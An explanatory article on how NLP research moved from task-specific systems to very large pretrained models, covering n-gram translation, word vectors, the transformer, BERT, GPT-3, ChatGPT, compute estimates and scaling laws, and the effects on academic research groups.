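# The shift to ever-larger models in natural language processing research and what it did to academic labs

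## Background: language research, pretrained models and the meaning of scale

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) build and study computer systems that handle human language. The field has roots in the 1940s and draws on both computer science and linguistics. Until about 2018, most NLP researchers built a separate system for each task. By 2026, the field centered on a few very large models that could each perform many tasks, most of them built by companies. These models cost more than university groups could spend, so the groups had to work out what useful research they could still do.

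### One task, one dataset, one model

NLP researchers have long worked on tasks such as machine translation, parsing and sentiment classification. Machine translation turns text in one language into text in another. Parsing recovers grammatical structure. In "She announced this in January", a parser marks "she" as the subject of "announced" and "this" as its object. Sentiment classification gives a piece of text, such as a film review, a label like "positive" or "negative". *Main Conference*, the 2026 call for papers from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which organizes the field's main meetings, still lists all three among its topics.

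Before 2018 a doctoral student working on sentiment would typically start with a labelled dataset, say several thousand reviews that people had marked as positive or negative. The student held some back as a test set, trained a model designed for this one task on the rest, and counted how often it labelled the test reviews correctly. A test set that many groups used became a benchmark, and researchers often made the case for their work by beating the best earlier score on it. In their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe this kind of classification from labelled data as the field's dominant method until 2019.

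Researchers could reuse little from one project to the next. A sentiment classifier was no use for parsing, and a group that changed tasks needed new labels. Scores could also mislead. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that a model trained on a narrow dataset can exploit accidental patterns in it, so a human-level score may exaggerate how well the model does the underlying task.

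### Predicting the next word

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model given the fragment "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program picks a word from this distribution, adds it to the fragment and runs the model again. If it picks "all", the most likely next word is "the", with a probability of 0.77. Repeating this step produces sentences and eventually whole documents.

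A modern language model is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English a token is usually a whole word, but words in other languages are split more often. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers.

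Pretraining sets the parameters by having the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. Predicting well also requires knowledge beyond grammar. A model that reliably completes "The square root of 4 is" has picked up a little arithmetic, and one that can name the author of *A Room of One's Own* has picked up a fact about Virginia Woolf. This is roughly why a model trained only to predict the next token is useful for so many other tasks.

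There are two main ways to apply a pretrained model to a task. Fine-tuning continues the training on a labelled dataset for that task, which changes the model's parameters. According to Brown and colleagues, these datasets typically contain thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. In prompting, the user describes the task in words, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model continues the text without any change to its parameters. A prompt for OpenAI's GPT-3, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2020, had room for about ten to a hundred examples.

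To classify sentiment by prompting, Jurafsky and Martin give a model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and check whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable next token. The researcher needs no labelled reviews for training and no new model, and can use the same model for a different task, such as answering a question about Charles Darwin.

Post-training means training a pretrained model further to make it more useful. A model that has only been pretrained is poor at following instructions. When researchers told an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it wrote another instruction, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Developers fix this by training the model on sample instructions with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Many now add a stage of training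 on problems, often mathematical, whose answers a program can check.

A large language model (LLM) is a pretrained model with billions of parameters or more that produces text and performs many tasks on instruction. The minimum size is not fixed, but BERT, the pretrained model Google released in 2018, does not count as an LLM because it had only a few hundred million parameters and researchers fine-tuned it mostly to label text.

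### Compute and the rule C = 6ND

NLP researchers use "scale" to mean parameters, training tokens and compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Most of this calculation happens on GPUs, chips originally developed for graphics.

A rule of thumb ties the three quantities together:

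C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derive the 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by counting the operations for each parameter and token. In the forward pass through the network, each parameter takes part in two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error, takes about twice as much calculation, or four more operations.

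For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the rule gives

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10²³ operations because they use a more exact parameter count of 174.6 billion. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would need 3,640 days, or just under ten years. In practice, a developer spreads the work over a great many GPUs, which it has to own or rent.

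The same arithmetic works for other models. The inputs below for BERT-Large and GPT-3 come from Brown and colleagues, and those for Meta's Llama 3.1 come from Jurafsky and Martin.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | 6ND, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large (2018) | 355 million | 250 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |

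Training GPT-3 took roughly 590 times as much compute as training BERT-Large, and Llama 3.1 took about 116 times as much as GPT-3. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,600 times as much as GPT-3.

The first jump in the table, from BERT-Large to GPT-3, came almost entirely from adding parameters, while the second, from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1, came mostly from adding text. Under the rule, a developer can trade parameters against tokens for a fixed C, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains. GPT-3's compute could also have trained a model a tenth of the size on ten times the text. To judge which split gives the lower error, researchers use scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data or its compute.

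C = 6ND is an approximation. It ignores the part of the calculation that grows with the length of the text the model takes in at once, though by Kaplan and colleagues' formula that part is under 2 per cent for GPT-3. It also assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. Some designs use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and N should then count only those.

The rule covers only a single training run, which is a more important limit when comparing budgets. It leaves out failed runs, the smaller experiments that come before the big one, and everything that happens after training. Running a finished model takes only the forward pass, about 2N operations per token, but for GPT-3 that is still some 350 billion operations per token. A university group that uses large models but never trains one still pays for this computation, either in GPUs or in fees to whoever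 runs the model.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

What outsiders can do with a model depends on how much of it the developer releases. The developer of a closed model, such as GPT-3, keeps the parameters private and lets people use the model only through a website or a programming interface. Sam Bowman, who was a professor at New York University when GPT-3 came out, recalled in a 2025 oral history in Quanta Magazine that for a while the field frowned on studies mainly about GPT-3, because it was a private product that researchers had to pay to use.

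An open-weight model, such as Llama 3.1, is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Researchers with suitable hardware can run the model themselves, fine-tune it and examine its internal workings, but the developer may still keep the training data and code secret. The developer of a fully open model publishes those too, along with records of the training.

Access to the training data matters because a benchmark score means little if the test questions were already in the training text. Brown and colleagues could check this for GPT-3 because they had the text. They found that a bug had let some test material through their filter, decided that retraining would cost too much, and left out several benchmarks that overlapped almost completely with the training data. A university group with only the downloaded weights could not have run the same search.

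### How the field publishes

NLP researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers much as journals do in other fields. The main NLP conferences are ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and its sister conferences EMNLP and NAACL. Authors first send a paper of four or eight pages to a shared system called ACL Rolling Review, where reviewers assess it without knowing who wrote it. The authors can then revise and resubmit the paper, or "commit" it and its reviews to a particular conference, whose chairs decide whether to accept it. For ACL 2026, the last submission deadline was 5 January, decisions came on 4 April, and the meeting took place in San Diego in early July.

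A committed paper can be accepted to the main conference, accepted to a second tier called Findings, or rejected. Findings began at EMNLP in 2020. According to *EMNLP Findings* (2020), an open letter about the scheme, the organisers planned to choose the main-conference papers first and then go through the rest for work that deserved publication. ACL's *Acceptance Decision* (2021) describes Findings papers as work that the committee considered solid but did not accept to the main conference.

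Main-conference and Findings papers both go into the ACL Anthology, an online archive. Findings papers usually come without a talk, and KInIT's *Quality of ACL "Findings"*, a citation analysis from a Slovak research institute, notes that many researchers remain unconvinced of their quality. Institutions list the tiers separately when they announce results. For example, MCML (2026), a machine-learning centre in Munich, listed its 38 papers at ACL 2026 as 21 main, 14 Findings and 3 workshop papers.

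According to ACL's *Proceedings of the Conference* (2026), that year's meeting drew 12,148 submissions and accepted 2,296 (18.9 per cent) for the main conference and 2,163 (17.8 per cent) for Findings. These rates understate a paper's chances at the final decision because they count every paper whose authors named ACL as their preferred venue, even if they did not commit it after reading the reviews. Authors committed only 6,564 papers, and ACL accepted about two thirds of those for the main conference or Findings.

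*Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* has also grown quickly, from 976 papers for ACL 2024 to 1,388 for ACL 2025, according to the archive's own list. Any count of "ACL papers" over time therefore depends heavily on whether it includes this second tier.

NLP researchers also submit to the general machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Many papers could go to either these or the NLP conferences. Google's researchers presented BERT at NAACL, an NLP conference, in 2019, and OpenAI's presented GPT-3 at NeurIPS in 2020.

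### Who does the research

University groups, company labs and non-profit institutes publish at these conferences. A university group usually consists of a professor, several doctoral students and perhaps one or two postdoctoral researchers. Companies with their own research labs include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The best-known non-profit is the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle.

Many people work in both academia and industry. Jared Kaplan listed both Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI as affiliations on the scaling-law paper, and Ellie Pavlick, one of the researchers in Quanta Magazine's oral history, works at both Brown University and Google DeepMind. The committee that ran ACL 2026 was mostly academic but included employees of Meta, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia.

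Two early pretrained models, ELMo and ULMFiT, came out of non-profits and academia, according to *NLP Research in the Era of LLMs*, a December 2023 article in the newsletter NLP News. By then, the article says, pretraining a leading model was prohibitively expensive for anyone outside a few industry labs.

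## How large pretrained models replaced task-specific systems

### Google's n-gram models

Companies had pulled ahead of universities once before, in machine translation. In 2005 Franz Och, a translation researcher who had joined Google the year before, gave an invited talk at an ACL workshop. One slide plotted translation accuracy against the amount of text used to build Google's system, and accuracy kept rising past a trillion words. According to *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2023), professors in the audience panicked about grant applications they had already submitted, and doctoral students about their unfinished dissertations. This account relies on the memory of one of the paper's authors, who was in the room.

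Google published the method two years later. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens of text. To translate a French sentence f, a system of this type searches for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

Here P(f | e) is the probability that the English text e would be translated into French as f. Estimating it takes texts in both languages, such as United Nations proceedings, and such texts are scarce. P(e), the language model, is the probability of e as a piece of English. It can be estimated from English text alone, which is plentiful on the web, so this was the part Google could scale up.

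The language model was a very large table of how often each n-gram, or run of n words, occurred. In a patent application with the same title, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) explain the counting with three short texts: "a rose", "is a rose" and "a rose is a rose". Each text goes to a different machine, which counts the words in it. Other machines then add up the results and get four of "a", four of "rose" and two of "is". Counting pairs of words in the same way shows that "is" follows "rose" one time out of four, so the model gives "is" a probability of one quarter after "rose".

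Most long runs of words never turn up, even in 2 trillion tokens. Google's team handled this with a method they named Stupid Backoff. If the table has no entry for a run, the program drops the earliest word, looks up the shorter run and multiplies the result by a penalty, for example 0.4. In the three scraps, "rose" never comes straight after "is", so the program takes the overall frequency of "rose", four words in ten, and gives it a score of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. These scores aren't true probabilities, because they don't add up to one, but they come straight from the counts and take very little computation.

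These models held up to 300 billion n-grams, which is more than the number of parameters GPT-3 had in 2020. Counting each n-gram as a parameter overstates their relative scale, though, because they looked up only a few entries to score a word, while GPT-3 used every parameter.

University groups had neither the machines nor the software to do this. Heafield, Pouzyrevsky and colleagues report in *Scalable Modified Kneser-Ney Language Model Estimation* that Google needed 400 machines for two days to process 31 billion words with a more careful method of smoothing the counts. SRILM, a toolkit that academics used, kept its n-grams in the memory of a single computer. Brants and Xu (2009) found in *Distributed Language Models* that each doubling of the text improved translation by about the same amount, even at 2 trillion tokens, so each further gain of that size took twice as much text as the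 one before.

Academics caught up in 2013. Heafield and colleagues sorted the n-gram counts on disk and built a model from 126 billion tokens on one machine in 2.8 days. Adding it to the University of Edinburgh's translation system gained 0.8 points in each of three language pairs on BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a machine's output matches human translations. Their hardware was modest compared with Google's, but the compressed model still took up 643 gigabytes, and they ran it on a machine with a terabyte of memory. An academic group won that year's competition for translation into English. N-gram models fell out of use not long afterward, but Saphra and colleagues read the episode as a sign that such gaps are temporary.

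### Word vectors

An n-gram table treats every word as a separate item, so a million occurrences of "red car" add nothing to its count for "scarlet car". Researchers had long tried to solve this by giving each word a vector, a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses had similar vectors. Neural networks could learn these vectors but took a long time to train.

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues at Google, in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), simplified the network so that it could train on more text. They removed its hidden layer, which required the most computation. In one of their two designs, the program adjusts each word's vector to better predict the words up to ten positions away on either side. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Directions between vectors also carry meaning. If you take the vector for "king",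 subtract "man" and add "woman", the nearest word is "queen".

The researchers turned such analogies into a test. Their design, which used 640 numbers per word, got 55 per cent of the questions about meaning right, against 23 per cent for an older neural language model and 9 per cent for a recurrent one that had taken eight weeks to train. The vectors for the 82,000-word vocabulary in that comparison contained about 52 million numbers in total. The simpler designs could learn good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. A follow-up paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), reports a version that could train on more than 100 billion words a day on one machine.

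A university lab could afford to train word vectors, or could download existing ones. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, found that 21 per cent of the papers added to the ACL Anthology in 2019 cited GloVe, a method for making word vectors that came from Stanford. Researchers still built a separate network for each task, with the vectors as its first layer. Each word had a single vector, so "bank" had the same one whether it meant a riverbank or a lender. ELMo, in 2018, produced a different vector for each use of a word, but its vectors also fed into systems designed for individual tasks.

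### The transformer

Translation researchers had meanwhile turned to neural networks. By 2016 these had swept the field's annual competitions, and Google Translate had replaced its phrase-based system with one. Most were recurrent, meaning they process a sentence one word at a time, and each step needs the result of the last. GPUs are fast because they do many calculations at once, so a recurrent network leaves much of that capacity unused.

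Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, threw out recurrence altogether. Their network, the transformer, relies on an operation called attention. For every token it computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens in the sentence, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Written for all tokens together, this is

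Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V are the stacked queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key, which was 64 in this model. The softmax function produces the weights. Dividing by √d stops the comparisons from growing so large that training stalls. In "The dog skipped its dinner because it was ill", the word "it" can draw mostly on "dog", however many words lie between them. No token has to wait for its neighbour, so a GPU can handle the whole sentence in one go.

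The transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on a standard English-to-German translation test. The best earlier result, 26.36, came from an ensemble of networks that took more than three times as much compute to train. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) lists the winner of the 2014 competition, a phrase-based system with a large n-gram model, at 20.7 on the same test. The encoder of the largest transformer, the half that processes the source sentence, had about 100 million parameters. Training took three and a half days on a single machine with eight GPUs, which many university groups could have managed.

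Few of the 19 current and former NLP researchers interviewed for Quanta Magazine's oral history recall foreseeing the shift to large pretrained models. Their accounts are edited recollections, some of events eight years earlier, from people the magazine chose. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University described a workshop at which Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the transformer's inventors, stressed that its design owed little to any insight about language. She said the audience came away thinking it was "all just hacks". Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, recalled his research team deciding that transformers were a passing fad.

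Raymond Mooney, who ran a reading group on the paper at the University of Texas, still considers the transformer the wrong model of how language works. He said he hadn't realized what it could do with enough data. Nazneen Rajani, one of his students in the group, remembered thinking that it looked like a turning point.

### BERT and the benchmark race

A second Google team showed what the transformer meant for the rest of the field. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained a transformer on 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, having it fill in gaps instead of predicting the next word. For each passage, a program picks 15 per cent of the tokens at random, then blanks out most of them, swaps a few for random words and leaves a few unchanged, so "my dog is hairy" might become "my dog is apple". The model has to recover the original words using the context on both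 sides, whereas a model that predicts the next token can use only what comes before.

BERT came in two sizes. BERT-Base had 110 million parameters, to match the first GPT model, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. BERT-Large had 340 million by its makers' count, though Brown and colleagues later put it at 355 million. Pretraining BERT-Large took four days on 64 of Google's TPU chips. Google then released the code and the parameters. To adapt BERT to a task, a researcher added one small output layer and fine-tuned the whole model on labelled examples. Anyone starting from the released model could reproduce each result in the paper in only an hour on one cloud TPU, or a few hours on a GPU.

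Devlin and colleagues tested BERT on GLUE, a benchmark created in 2018 by researchers including Sam Bowman and Julian Michael. GLUE combined nine language-understanding tasks into one score and ranked systems on a public leaderboard. BERT-Large scored 80.5, against 72.8 for OpenAI's model. The results for four of the tasks show where BERT improved on earlier systems. The averages in the last row leave out one faulty task, so they are higher than the official scores.

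| Task | Labelled training examples | Best before GPT | GPT | BERT-Base | BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 392,000 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 67,000 | 93.2 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| Is this an acceptable English sentence? (CoLA) | 8,500 | 35.0 | 45.4 | 52.1 | 60.5 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 2,500 | 61.7 | 56.0 | 66.4 | 70.1 |
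| Average of eight tasks | | 74.0 | 75.1 | 79.6 | 82.1 |

Sentiment classification had little room left for improvement. The large gains came on tasks with few labelled examples, where a network trained from scratch had little to learn from. This was bad for researchers whose work consisted of designing a network for one such task.

Size accounted for only part of the gain. BERT-Base had as many parameters as GPT and still beat it by 4.5 points on average. It was also trained on more text, but when Devlin's team retrained it on that same text to use only the words to the left of each position, its accuracy at spotting paraphrases fell from 86.5 to 77.5 per cent. Size clearly helped too, since accuracy on the same task rose from 79.8 per cent with a 3-layer model to 87.8 per cent with BERT-Large's 24 layers. The task has only 3,600 training examples, and researchers would usually have expected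 such a large model to do badly with so few.

"So many projects were dropped on the floor when BERT was released," Michael told Quanta Magazine. Anna Rogers, then a postdoctoral researcher, remembered her group concluding that it would just have to work on BERT because that was the trend. Gururaja and colleagues found that 46.7 per cent of the papers in the ACL Anthology for 2021 cited BERT, a higher share than any other method had reached in a single year. The transformer paper came next, at 27 per cent. Citing BERT isn't the same as using it, as they point out, but the figure suggests that many researchers had come to describe their work in relation to one model.

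Progress on benchmarks sped up. BERT had already narrowly beaten the published human score on SQuAD, which tests question answering on Wikipedia passages. Models passed the human baseline on GLUE in 2019, about a year after its release. Its makers replaced it that year with SuperGLUE, a set of eight harder tasks, and models passed the human baseline there at the start of 2021. One of the 26 researchers whom Gururaja's team interviewed contrasted this pace with part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on), where progress had taken about 20 years.

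Bowman often had to check leaderboard submissions for spam, so he saw the results as they came in. He told Quanta that more and more of the submissions were scaled-up versions of old or simple ideas. Michael noticed the same thing and found it dull. Bowman started to wonder what would happen if the trend continued for a few more years. He said most of his colleagues at the time assumed that transformers would need new breakthroughs to get much better than BERT. By then, researchers at OpenAI were fitting scaling laws to the trend.

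Academic labs could still work fairly comfortably in the BERT years. Google had paid for the pretraining, but anyone could download the model, study how it worked and improve on it with one or two GPUs.

### GPT-3 and "API science"

GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as BERT-Large and over 100 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. It also removed the separate training for each task, the step on which most academics had been working.

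A researcher who wants to label film reviews can give a large pretrained model three short reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth without a label. After three such pairs, the most probable continuation is the missing label. The model retains nothing from this prompt when it processes the next one. To translate from French, she types some French sentences with their English versions instead. Researchers call this few-shot prompting. With BERT, she would typically have needed thousands of labelled reviews to fine-tune the model for the first task, and a different kind of model for the second, because BERT was not built to write text.

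GPT-3 was not yet the most accurate system on most benchmarks. With 32 examples per task in the prompt, it averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE. Brown and colleagues compared this with 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT-Large and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system of the time. A group that trained a model for a specific task could still beat GPT-3 by a wide margin. People were impressed that GPT-3 came as close as it did without being trained for these tasks.

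Chris Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, got early access to GPT-3 and tried it on the problems from his recent doctoral students' dissertations. He told Quanta Magazine that work that had taken a student five years looked like something he could reproduce in a month, and called it a "career-existential crisis". Christopher Potts at Stanford tried to use logic questions to show that GPT-3 was a party trick, but ended up admitting to his group that it was more than that. These were first impressions, and other researchers remembered the flaws. Yejin Choi judged about two-thirds of the model's common-sense answers good, up from almost none for GPT-2. Rajani recalled that it would answer no when asked whether women should be allowed to vote.

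Researchers could not examine GPT-3's internals as they had BERT's, because they could reach it only through OpenAI's paid programming interface (API). Critics mocked studies done through the API as "API science". Michael told Quanta that one side thought experiments on a product nobody could reproduce were not science, while the other thought the field had to work at the frontier, and this was the frontier. Rogers had considered building another benchmark but gave up the idea, saying that finding out what GPT-3 could do was "product testing for free".

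The researchers in Gururaja's interviews were divided in a similar way. One, who worked on large models in industry, compared them to the particle accelerator at CERN, a single machine that physicists share and no one laboratory could build alone. Gururaja and colleagues object that CERN is a public institution. Most interviewees doubted that experiments on such closed models were scientifically valid. One brought up an old complaint about studies that relied on Google's search engine in the early 2000s.

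How much the objection matters depends on the claim. If a paper reports that a model can summarize a contract, API access is nearly enough to check it, as long as the contract and its summary were not in the training text. But a paper might also explain why the model can do this, for instance by citing the amount of legal text in its training data. Testing that explanation would require training a second model with less legal text and comparing the two, which only the company could do. A company can also change or withdraw the model behind an API, and then nobody can repeat even the simpler experiment.

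Academics could not easily ignore the closed models, because reviewers expected comparisons with them. One interviewee remembered that in the n-gram years everybody knew Google's translation system was better, since it drew on the entire internet. Matching it was not a requirement then, the interviewee said, "but now it is, right?"

The arguments over scale merged with an older one about meaning. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a highly intelligent octopus that taps into messages between two people. They argued that it could learn to imitate the messages perfectly and still have no idea what life on land is like, and that a language model that learns only from text would be in the same position. Michael wrote a rebuttal as long as the paper. The next year "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru and others, shifted the dispute to the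 harms of very large models. Several people Quanta interviewed said the field had split into camps. Julie Kallini, then an undergraduate, noticed that the professors she looked up to were on different sides, and she didn't know which to join.

In the summer of 2022, researchers surveyed the NLP community on about 30 contentious statements, including the claim that scaling would solve practically any important problem. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, read the survey at his first ACL conference and thought the people who believed in scaling sounded like "nutcases".

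### ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was a descendant of GPT-3, post-trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and OpenAI did not publish its number of parameters. It was not an enormous step for researchers who had spent time with GPT-3. Callison-Burch told Quanta Magazine that he hadn't predicted ChatGPT but felt prepared because he had already had his crisis in 2020. Many other researchers had not been through one, and now their students, deans and relatives could all try ChatGPT for free.

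EMNLP met in Abu Dhabi about a week later. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI remembered dread and confusion. People kept asking over lunch and in the corridors what was left to work on, and he heard someone ask whether this would be the last NLP conference. Rajani, who worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and the software to run them, gave a keynote there. A few days later, her manager called to say that the company had dismissed part of its research team and that those who stayed would work on either pretraining or post-training. She said most of them had chosen their own projects until then.

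Beltagy recalled that many of the problems his colleagues had been working on disappeared in a day. Researchers are used to losing a project when a rival publishes first, but McCoy said ChatGPT did this to "entire types of research". Potts used to concentrate on sentiment classification, but he said such questions have become peripheral as the field works on generating text.

Doctoral students had the most to lose. A student three years into a dissertation on summarization, for example, already had a method, baselines and a half-written argument for why the problem was hard. Dugan said older students "had to pivot hard" because they could now simply apply a language model, which left nothing intellectual to do in their topics. Callison-Burch said that some students formed support groups and that it helps to have tenure at such a time. One of Mooney's students thought about dropping out because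 the important work seemed to have moved to industry, and Mooney wasn't sure the student was wrong. The student stayed. Dugan knew of nobody who quit, though he saw people put off their work and grow cynical. Kallini, who began her doctorate in 2023, tried to learn the fundamentals of machine learning well so that she wouldn't depend on a passing trend.

The mood was still low in March 2023, when OpenAI announced GPT-4. A Twitter user named Andriy Mulyar wrote that his feed was full of doctoral students having an existential crisis, and Saphra and colleagues cite his post as typical of that month.

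It's hard to tell from the oral history how much work researchers abandoned, because nobody in it gives a count. Students who left the field are unlikely to appear in it, since Quanta looked for people with a story to tell about NLP, and Dugan could speak only for those he knew. Gururaja and colleagues, who conducted interviews from November 2022 to May 2023, were also unlikely to reach such students because they spoke only to people with at least three publications. Their interviews do clarify what researchers meant by "solved", a word people used freely that winter. When asked, most interviewees qualified it, saying that a dataset could be solved but a problem rarely or never could.

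Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India gave Quanta Magazine an example of a problem that ChatGPT left open. The first idea in India was to let the models work in English and translate the output. But a word-for-word Hindi translation of a school problem in which John and Mary divide a key lime pie will puzzle most Indian pupils, who have never heard of the dish. Bali became more interested in how to make the model itself fit the culture.

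By the time EMNLP met again, in Singapore in December 2023, many people had answered the question from Abu Dhabi by studying the language models themselves. Dugan remembered walking past posters on prompting and evaluating them "all the way down" the hall, and it seemed to him that there were more people in the building than good ideas. McCoy complained that researchers had become "LLM-ologists", often studying models whose training data they had never seen. Pavlick agreed that the label fit her but defended the work, because she could see no way to understand language without an account of what these models are doing.

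### Reasoning models and agents

ChatGPT began its answer at once, but from 2024 companies released reasoning models, which write out a long stretch of working before answering. Developers produce them largely through post-training on problems with checkable answers. Companies have also turned models into agents by having a program run them in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as searching the web or running a test, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from there.

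Parsing, translation and sentiment classification once required three separate systems. In late 2026, a user can get a single large model to do any of them with a one-sentence request. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest models, all of which are closed. The three companies don't publish parameter counts for their leading models, and OpenAI has not given one for a flagship model since GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind.

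## Why larger models kept winning

Companies kept building larger models largely because they could estimate beforehand how much better a larger one would predict text. Few other kinds of research allow such an estimate. A new network design may or may not help, and its inventor usually has to build it to find out.

### Kaplan's power laws

Researchers learned to forecast a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. If a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "all" comes next, that token contributes 0.82. At half that probability, it would contribute 1.51. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero on real text, because a writer could nearly always have continued in more than one way.

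Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that store the vocabulary, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. When neither the amount of text nor the length of training held a model back, its loss closely followed

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The loss follows a power law in the number of parameters, N, so multiplying N by a given factor lowers the loss by the same percentage at any starting size. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 16 per cent. The loss followed similar curves for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050.

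Increasing compute tenfold lowered the loss by only about 11 per cent, but the improvement was very steady. Some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range, and Kaplan's team saw no sign of them levelling off at the upper end, though they noted that the curves must flatten eventually.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) reported that, with the number of parameters fixed, changing a network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 barely affected the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. A doctoral student who spent a year on a better arrangement of layers might well gain less than a company got by doubling the parameters.

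Kaplan's team also advised developers to use most of any additional compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3, which came out a few months later, was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Other developers built models with as many as 530 billion parameters but still trained them on about 300 billion tokens.

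### Chinchilla

These models were too big for the amount of text they had seen, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded. The team, at Google's sister company DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways. One was to fit a formula to the final losses:

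L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text.

Here is the formula at work on three models, each with 20 training tokens per parameter.

| | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens |
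|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (6ND), in FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| E | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Predicted loss | 2.58 | 2.13 | 1.91 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.45, which raises the probability the model gives the right token from a geometric average of about 8 per cent to about 12 per cent. The next hundredfold increase lowers the loss by only 0.22. The developer pays a hundred times as much for half the improvement, but knows roughly how large the improvement will be before spending the money.

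The best split of a fixed budget follows from the same formula. Substitute D = C/6N, and the loss is lowest where

aA/N^a = bB/D^b

The best model size N therefore grows with compute C as C^(b/(a+b)), and the best amount of training text D grows as C^(a/(a+b)). If a and b are equal, both exponents are one half, so with ten times the compute, the best model is about 3.2 times as large and is trained on about 3.2 times as much text. The fitted values of a and b are close, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant as compute grows. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes this as the key insight of the Chinchilla work. In practice, developers took the ratio to be about 20 tokens per parameter.

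Hoffmann's team attributed the Kaplan result partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run, so the loss measured partway through was higher than it would have been if the schedule had ended there. This made training on less text look worse than it was. Many of the Kaplan models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly as models grow.

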